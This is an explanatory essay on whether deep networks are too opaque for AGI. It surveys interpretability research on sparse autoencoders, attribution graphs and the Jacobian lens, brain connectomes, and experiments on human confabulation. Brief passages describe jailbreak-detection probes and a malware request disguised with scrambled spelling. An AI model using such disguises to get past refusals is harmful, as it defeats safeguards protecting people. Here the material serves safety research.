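# Are deep neural networks too opaque for artificial general intelligence? The argument and the comparison with human minds

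## What the critics claim, and what the terms mean

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such networks run today's chatbots, image recognisers and translation systems. Several companies hope to develop them into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across the broad range of intellectual work they do. Critics object that nobody can read, repair or maintain such a program as engineers do with ordinary software, and conclude that AGI needs a different technology, or at least an additional one. The usual reply is that the human mind has the same defects. Nobody can read a brain either, and people are slow to correct their habits, yet society counts them as intelligent and lets them fly aircraft and perform surgery. Both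 sides use words such as "transparent" loosely, and part of the dispute is about what those words mean.

### How a network is built and trained

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and another number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its output. Input units hold the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. Output units give the answer, such as which digit the picture shows. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and "deep" refers only to how many of them there are.

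Training starts from arbitrary weights. The computer runs the network on an example whose answer is already known and measures the error, L. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight w, how fast the error would change if that weight changed. Gradient descent shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After enough examples, the outputs are mostly correct. A well-known photograph recogniser of 2012 had 60 million weights and 650,000 units, and trained on about a million examples from roughly a thousand categories, according to Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique on which later sceptics have built. The networks behind chatbots learn from text in the same way, with the next word as the answer, and the largest have far more weights.

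Nobody in this process writes down how to recognise a 7. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, explained in a lecture, *Creating Software with Machine Learning* (2017), that the programmer of ordinary software sets out every step, while in machine learning the programmer supplies examples and the computer finds the program. He told his audience that he could recognise his friends' faces but had no idea how he did it, so he could never have written out the steps. Learning from examples can also save a lot of labour. Norvig's slides *Verification and Validation of AI Software* (2016) compare a spelling corrector that has more than 2,000 lines of code per language with a 21-line one that learns from a body of text. The short program learns a table of word counts that anyone can read, so learning from data does not by itself make a program unreadable.

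### A working definition of AGI

"Human level" is a vague standard for AGI, and researchers disagree about where to set it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth ten per cent of the total score, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Marcus, a leading critic, supports this definition, having co-written the paper.

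Others reject it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and argues for measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted the leading definitions by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, replacement of paid labour, rank on a scale of capability, a profile on psychological tests, or efficiency in acquiring skills. He then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against each definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the performance-based definition. The scoring was his own, and no second rater has checked it.

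None of these criteria depends on how well anyone understands the system. A critic who holds that an opaque program cannot be AGI therefore needs an argument beyond the definition, either about engineering or about what opacity prevents.

### The claim as Marcus put it

Marcus lists ten limits of deep learning, the fifth of which is that it is "not sufficiently transparent". In conventional programs, programmers give variables readable names, such as "last_character_typed", but a neural network's developers can identify its parts only by position, for example as the activity of the i-th node in layer j of module k. Marcus considers this a liability in fields such as finance and medicine, where users may want to know how a system reached a decision. He adds that opacity can also lead to serious bias problems.

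His tenth limit is that deep learning is hard to engineer with. He cites the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, who says that engineers build an aircraft engine out of simpler systems whose performance they can guarantee, while machine learning offers no comparable guarantees. He also cites Norvig's remark that machine learning does not yet have the "incrementality, transparency and debuggability" of classical programming. Incrementality means being able to build a program piece by piece and check each piece before adding the next.

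In a 2017 lecture, Norvig explained the reasoning behind the remark. Engineers can trace a bug in an ordinary program to the module that takes in good data and puts out bad data. They can't isolate a bug this way in a machine-learning system, because "everything affects everything". Norvig did not present the difficulty as permanent. Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig Highlights Challenges of ML-based Development*, a short notice of the 2016 talk that Marcus cites, quotes him as saying that the industry has decades of experience verifying regular software but lacks comparable experience with machine learning.

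Marcus's conclusions are milder than these complaints might suggest. He wrote that it "remains unclear" how much opacity matters in the long run. It might not matter in a robust and self-contained system, but it could matter crucially for debugging when a network is one component of a larger system. He finds no flaw in the underlying mathematics and wants to keep deep learning as one tool among several, combined with symbolic systems, which are programs that work on explicit facts and rules that people can read. His main reason for thinking that AGI requires something more is that networks perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, rather than their opacity.

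Later critics have been less careful. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a discussion of Marcus's paper, Tsimenidis (2020) claims that networks meet no standard of interpretability, that systems in which networks feed other networks "might well be impossible to debug", and that nobody should trust black boxes with high-stakes decisions.

### Four properties that can come apart

A system is opaque if a person with full access to it still cannot say why it produces a given output. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system produces its outputs. Researchers also use the word for the work of making systems easier to understand. Debuggability is how easily people can reproduce a fault in a system, find its cause, correct it, and check that nothing else has broken. Maintainability is how easily and safely people can keep a working system correct as facts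 and requirements change.

A readable program can be hard to debug. For example, a booking program might occasionally sell the same seat twice because two requests reach the seat record at almost the same moment. Any competent programmer could follow the code, but reproducing the fault might take weeks because it depends on timing that nobody controls.

A readable program can also be hard to keep correct. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that uses logistic regression (in essence a weighted sum that yields a probability) and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits or opening new accounts, without becoming more likely to repay, and the scores may then lose their predictive power. The hand-written spelling corrector on Norvig's slides needs another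 2,000 lines of code for each additional language.

People can sometimes debug opaque programs. Lipton retells a case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The model had learned from records in which patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them had died. A team could track down that fault even in a network whose weights nobody can read. It would change the asthma entry from no to yes in a set of test cases, leave everything else alone, see the predicted risk fall, and go back to the records to find out why. People can also maintain a program without understanding it. The owner of a speech recogniser can retrain it every month on fresh recordings and release the new version only if it makes fewer mistakes on a fixed test, without knowing what any of the weights stand for.

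### Secrecy, procedure and explanation

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. A company or state may keep the program secret, the public may lack the training to read code, or the scale and character of a machine-learning system may make its workings too hard for people to understand. Disclosure can remove the first and education the second, but neither is enough to make a large network understandable. Some companies publish their networks' weights, yet the weights alone don't show an expert why a network gave a particular answer. By contrast, a bank may refuse loans using a secret two-line rule that its own staff understand perfectly. The case against networks as a technology concerns only the third kind of opacity, which remains even when an expert has seen everything.

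It also concerns what a network has learned more than how it learned. The training procedure is a short piece of ordinary code, and its central step is the formula given earlier. Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, argued on the Communications of the ACM blog in 2023 that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and that we create the mystery ourselves. People expect the units of a dog recogniser to match features they would name themselves, such as a wet nose or fur. But people may recognise dogs by gait or head tilt without being able to say so, and a machine has even less reason to use human categories.

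Hill is right that the procedure is open to inspection, though "exactly" is too strong. As Lipton points out, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges on a unique solution. They have no such proof for deep networks, and no guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. Hill's suggestion that the search for meaningful units is misguided is also too strong as a general rule. Norvig describes image networks in which the first level picks out lines, the next eyes and noses, and the next whole faces. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case how much of a network's content people can put into words.

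Lipton mainly distinguishes transparency, which means understanding a model's mechanism, from explanations given after the fact. He divides transparency into three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third form, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure and means that people can prove things about it, such as that it will converge. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this scheme and calls interpretability ill-defined. It applies algorithmic transparency to the path between input and output instead of the training procedure, and this change in meaning is some evidence that interpretability is ill-defined.

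An explanation after the fact can be a verbal justification, a map of the pixels that most influenced an answer, or a list of similar cases. It may be useful without showing how the system reached its output, and it may mislead. Lipton observes that people have none of the three forms of transparency and are interpretable, if at all, only through explanations after the fact. Norvig, the engineer whom Marcus cites for the complaint, took the same view. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports him saying that people make a decision first and then generate an explanation, which may not be the true one. He preferred to check the outputs for bias over many cases.

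It matters a lot whether a critic is asking for transparency or explanation. No person is transparent in Lipton's sense. A chatbot can immediately offer an explanation, at least in form, by producing a fluent paragraph, but it is then difficult to find out whether the paragraph is accurate.

### What makes a large network opaque

Weights alone do not make a program opaque. Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1.5. The unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

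| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The unit computes the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Anyone can simulate it in their head, and every number has a plain meaning. Each weight gives its input one vote, and the bias requires more than one and a half votes. The unit is also easy to debug. Someone who wanted OR instead would change the bias to −0.5 and check the four possible inputs. Training is unlikely to produce such round numbers, but weights of 0.83 and 1.21 with a bias of −1.6 compute the same function, and checking the same four inputs proves it. Tsimenidis's claim that networks meet no standard of interpretability is therefore false for small networks. Lipton makes the general point that a compact network can be more transparent than an unwieldy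 list of rules or a deep decision tree.

Large networks have too many cases to check one by one. A single unit with 100 inputs of this kind has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10³⁰. Reading the weights is also impractical. At one per second, without stopping, reading the 60 million weights of the 2012 photograph recogniser would take almost two years, and reading a trillion would take more than 31,000. Size is only part of the problem. People can work with a telephone directory that has millions of entries, or a conventional program that has millions of lines, because the parts have names and a reader can consult one and ignore the rest.

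Distributed representation removes that shortcut. Training tends to spread what a network learns about any one thing over many units, and to give each unit a part in representing many things. Suppose that in some hidden layer, unit A is active for dogs and buses, and unit B for dogs and violins. The AND unit described above, with A and B as its inputs, would then detect dogs. But neither A nor B alone stands for "dog", and a person who sees only that A is active cannot tell a dog from a bus. If the network mistakes buses for lorries and an engineer weakens the connections out of A to fix this, the change also affects how the network handles dogs. In a real network, thousands of unlabelled units overlap in this way, which is what Norvig meant when he said that everything affects everything.

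### Three arguments and a rebuttal

The capability argument is that developers cannot turn an opaque system into AGI. The replacement argument is that a more legible technology could do the same work as neural networks and should replace them. The trust argument is that people could not rely on an opaque AGI even if someone built one. The human comparison is the rebuttal that human minds fail the same tests yet are generally intelligent and widely trusted.

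## How far the workings of a network or a brain can be read

Networks are much easier to examine than brains, although the comparison with human minds treats the two as opaque in much the same way. Anyone who has a network's weights can record the activity of every unit, repeat a run exactly by fixing the random numbers it uses, and alter any part to see what changes. No neuroscientist can do any of this with a whole human brain. Even with full access, researchers so far understand large networks only partly, mainly because of how the networks store what they have learned.

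### More features than units

In the earlier example, unit A was active for dogs and buses, and unit B for dogs and violins. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something a person can name, and these two units represent three features. If we write the activity of A and B as a pair of numbers, a dog gives (1, 1), a bus gives (1, 0) and a violin gives (0, 1). Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has units. But a picture containing both a bus and a violin also gives (1, 1), the code for a dog. This overlap does little harm if buses and violins seldom appear together.

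Superposition works much better in a real layer, which has thousands of units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a space with one dimension per unit. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but when n is large it can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles, so activity along one hardly registers along the others. Most features are also absent at any moment, so the small overlaps seldom add up to a mistake. A passage about tax law, for example, rarely involves violins.

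In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the mismatch between units and meaningful concepts as a major obstacle to understanding language models. Even a complete recording of the units' activity would not list the concepts, or features, that a reader wants to identify.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to turn unit activity into features. They first run the original network on a large body of text and record the activity of one layer at every token (a word or part of a word). Each recording, x, is a list of numbers, one per unit. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

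f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activity. The second grows with the total activity in f, so training pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of D is a direction that may correspond to a feature. Researchers label each direction by reading the passages in which its entry in f is most active. They can test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature in the original network and seeing how this affects the output.

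The dog example shows both why this works and how it can fail. If every column of D has length 1, the autoencoder can rebuild (1, 1) from the dog direction alone, at a strength of about 1.41, or from the bus and violin directions together, at a strength of 1 each. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the dog direction over the other two, whose strengths add up to 2. This gives the correct result when the picture shows a dog, but not when it shows a bus and a violin. The method finds a compact description of the activity, which may not be the one the network uses.

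### How an attribution graph traces a computation

A list of active features doesn't explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces a method for following the intermediate steps.

The main components of a language model are attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLPs. It takes their inputs and predicts their outputs using features, most of which are inactive at any one time. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

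Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model made of more readable parts. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts by testing only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

The researchers cannot explain a particular answer with a model that disagrees with the original half the time, so they correct it separately for each prompt. They add "error nodes" to make up for the transcoder's mistakes and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that one prompt. It is also much easier to analyse, because the influence of one feature on another is now the activity of the first, a, multiplied by a fixed weight, w, and a feature's total input is the sum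 of these products.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs, and its arrows are the products. Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by a fifth. Researchers label what remains and group similar features by hand. They then suppress some of these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

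### What the graphs revealed and missed

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The graph contained both the two-step route and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

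In a second case, Haiku planned a rhyme in advance, although it produces only one token at a time. It was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had done no planning in the other half or the transcoder had missed the features.

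These are real explanations, and they make predictions that could have failed, but they were chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. This is an informal estimate for one small model, and it doesn't mean that researchers understand a quarter of what networks do.

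Some of the failures follow from the method's design, which copies the model's attention patterns without explaining why the model moved information from one place to another. In one example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following the label "(b)", but left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers found separate features that seem to mark the correct option only after further investigation. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to also explain attention patterns in terms of features.

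Other failures concern the features themselves. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what made the model refuse. They also looked for a feature that made Haiku say "during", but no single feature was active in all twelve prompts that the model completed with that word. A concept that is simple for a person had split into many narrower features, and larger transcoders made the splitting worse.

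Researchers outside the original team have taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that anyone can use to trace models with published weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. But Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the graphs to show that a model is safe, because there is a substantial chance that the graphs would miss the relevant computation.

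### The change of strategy at Google DeepMind

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. In 2025 the team stopped prioritizing this work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned that if sparse autoencoders found the concepts a model really uses, they should help with some practical task unrelated to interpretability.

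They compared two kinds of detector for harmful requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion weights. One used features from a sparse autoencoder. The other was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity in one layer, with weights fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested both on different data, including new jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

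The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about twenty features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to the task.

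The autoencoder did help find accidental differences between the team's harmful and harmless examples, such as a tendency to end in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods on tasks of this kind. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

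These results are strong evidence against the idea that a sparse autoencoder produces a reliable list of a network's concepts. Smith and colleagues doubt that a single true set of concepts exists. The results do not invalidate the Dallas experiment, in which changing a group of features had a specific effect that the researchers predicted. A linear probe can detect a harmful request in a network that remains otherwise unreadable, but it cannot provide a list of the network's concepts, because researchers must already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it.

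### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

The most striking recent result comes from a different technique. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the part of a model's activity that it can readily turn into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity at one layer affects the final layer, both at the current position in the text and at later ones. For layer ℓ, they compute

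J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h is the activity, t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. It filters out what the activity happens to do in one sentence and keeps the words that it tends to promote in general. Multiplying an activity by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual conversion from its final layer to words, gives a ranked list of those words.

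Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, picking the replacement concept at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 per cent of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

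The activity that the lens can read never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the total variation in a layer, but it has a disproportionately large effect on this kind of reasoning. In a test with 90 questions, the researchers split the model's representation of the intermediate concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the readable part fixed. In another test, removing the most active readable directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

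Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part to the "global workspace" described by a theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The comparison is useful even to readers who reject the theory, because it suggests that the part of a system most involved in deliberate reasoning might be readable even if most of the system is not.

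The evidence still has large gaps. The lens identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, either because those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or because the lens cannot read it. Anthropic ran the experiments described here on its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

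### Wiring diagrams of brains

Neuroscientists have long hoped that a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, would show how a nervous system works. They have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, when John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. The four traced 302 neurons and several thousand connections through electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. The map has helped researchers identify the circuits behind particular behaviours, such as the worm's retreat when something touches its head, but four decades later it has not led to a full account of what the worm does.

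The map of the connections between neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* doesn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals that spread beyond their direct connections. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate individual neurons while recording the responses of others across the worm's head. Signals did not travel as models based on the anatomy predicted, and experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to these chemicals. An investigator who has an artificial network's weights knows the strength and sign of every connection, and signals travel only through those connections.

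In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simple simulation built from this wiring and from estimates of which chemical each neuron releases. With its sugar-sensing neurons activated, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help the fly start feeding. A connectome can therefore explain much about a short path from sensation to movement.

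In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The team had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers could compare wiring with function. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no one has completely mapped its connections. Researchers usually observe a healthy human brain at work with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue that typically contain a hundred thousand neurons or more.

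### A microprocessor as a test case

Better recordings might not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understand completely. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors as it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They had the chip's full wiring diagram and could record every transistor without error. Adequate methods should reveal how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and performs arithmetic.

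Neuroscientists study lesions to infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do once that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording began by applying this method to the chip, disabling its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. Each transistor performs a tiny operation that has nothing to do with any particular game, and a game stops working if it happens to depend on that operation. A neuroscientist looking only at the lesion results might have wrongly concluded that the chip contained a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

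Other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the pixel on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image, but this did not reveal the transistors' function. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical search for common patterns found a few real signals, including the chip's clock. None of the methods recovered the organisation an engineer would describe, with registers, an arithmetic unit and an instruction decoder.

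A microprocessor is a poor model of a brain in some ways. People designed it, it has little redundancy, and losing one transistor can stop it, while a brain keeps working even though it loses neurons all the time. But the weakness that the experiment exposed in the methods does not depend on the chip resembling a brain. The warning applies at least as much to interpretability researchers as to neuroscientists, because Jonas and Kording had the same advantages in studying their chip that interpretability researchers have in studying a network.

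Switching off a unit and seeing an ability disappear is no more informative in a network than in the chip. The swaps described earlier are better evidence. The model answered "Sacramento" when its Texas features were replaced with California features, which shows that these features carried information about which state was in question. Disabling the Texas features and seeing the model fail would have shown only that it needed them for something.

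### Why networks are easier to study

In his 2021 note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish this kind of interpretability research, argued that artificial networks may be much easier to reverse-engineer than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, and the network does not tire or learn while they study it. They have the connection weights as well as the wiring. Many networks also apply the same weights at every position in an image or text, which leaves fewer distinct parts to understand.

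His other reasons concern experiments. Researchers can alter a single unit precisely and see the effect on all the others. They can calculate which changes to an input would make a unit more active, and so construct the image that activates it most. They can also all study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who wants to check a colleague's finding about one neuron in a mouse must usually look for a similar neuron in a different mouse.

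Olah's advantages are real, and they weaken the standard comparison with humans because they make a network far easier to investigate than a brain. But people do not necessarily understand networks better. Jonas and Kording's chip was just as accessible, and the methods they tried still failed. Olah's advantages speed up the testing of ideas about a network, but somebody still has to find the right terms to describe it. Only people with the weights have these advantages. Companies withhold the weights of many leading models, so an outside researcher often has to study a model through its responses, much as a psychologist studies a person.

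### Explaining behaviour without reading neurons

People explain one another's behaviour without looking at neurons. If Maria wants to catch the six o'clock train and believes that it leaves from platform 4, her colleagues can predict where she will be at five to six. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. It predicts what something will do by assuming that it acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires, and Dennett also applied it to a chess computer. A defender of neural networks can argue that this is the level of explanation that matters, and that unreadable units are no more of an obstacle than unreadable neurons.

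Psychology is less reliable than this suggests. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published experiments. The original results were statistically significant in 97 per cent of cases, and the repeats in 36 per cent. Everyday predictions like the one about Maria are more dependable, partly because people resemble one another. Someone who has watched a few commuters knows a lot about the next one. Nobody has dealt with networks for as long as with people, and a company may replace a model within months with one that behaves differently.

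In other ways, the psychology of models has better tools than human psychology. A researcher can ask a model the same question ten thousand times, change one word each time, and start every trial with no memory of the last. When the weights are available, the researcher can also check a psychological explanation against the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues tested an everyday explanation, "It answered 8 because it was thinking of a spider", by replacing the thought of a spider with that of an ant. Researchers have no comparable way to replace a thought in a person's head.

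This level of explanation exists for models, but it covers only some of what they do. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines at roughly the right place, so it must have been using information about length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it how long the lines were, numbers appeared. Swapping those in the forties for ones in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where it broke its lines. Similarly, people can keep their balance without being able to say how. Psychologists have a reasonable idea of which human skills are automatic in this way, but Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which of a model's skills will be.

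## How well models and people explain their own decisions

Nobody can read a surgeon's neurons, but she can give reasons for her decisions. Chatbots also give reasons when asked, so a critic who cites this as a difference between surgeons and networks must show that people's self-explanations are more accurate than models'. A self-explanation is whatever a person or system says about the causes of its own decision, true or not. Psychologists call it confabulation when a person sincerely gives a false one.

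### Experiments in which people gave false reasons

The best-known evidence of confabulation comes from a mock consumer survey. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

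In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports bore little relation to the actual effect. For some answers no student reported an effect, and for others the number who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had actually influenced.

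Nisbett and Wilson also cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically responded within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third of them credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of these people said the useless hint had helped them and the swinging cord had not.

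Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. On this theory, a person's explanation is often right, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but she doesn't reach it by observing her own mind. They admit they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments show that healthy people confabulate about ordinary judgements but don't measure how often they do so in daily life.

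Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when they are asked to explain a choice they did not make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and then asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when every suspicion they voiced in later interviews is included.

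Most participants then justified a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the substituted face had. Independent raters judged these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so the switch did not always erase the original reason. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a switch.

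The effect also occurs with the taste of jam and the smell of tea, not only with faces, which may be unusually hard to put into words. In a 2010 study by Hall and others, people detected no more than a third of the switches overall. They missed at least half even when the switch was from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit.

In choice blindness experiments, some people explain a choice they never made, so the reasons they give cannot be the true ones. These false explanations can still be confident and detailed, which makes confidence and detail poor evidence of accuracy. The experiments do not show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that people normally confabulate their reasons, but call this a radical reading of their results.

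The most dramatic cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere then receives visual input only from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left usually controls speech. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand picked a chicken and his left hand a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the image of the snow. When they asked him why he had picked those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

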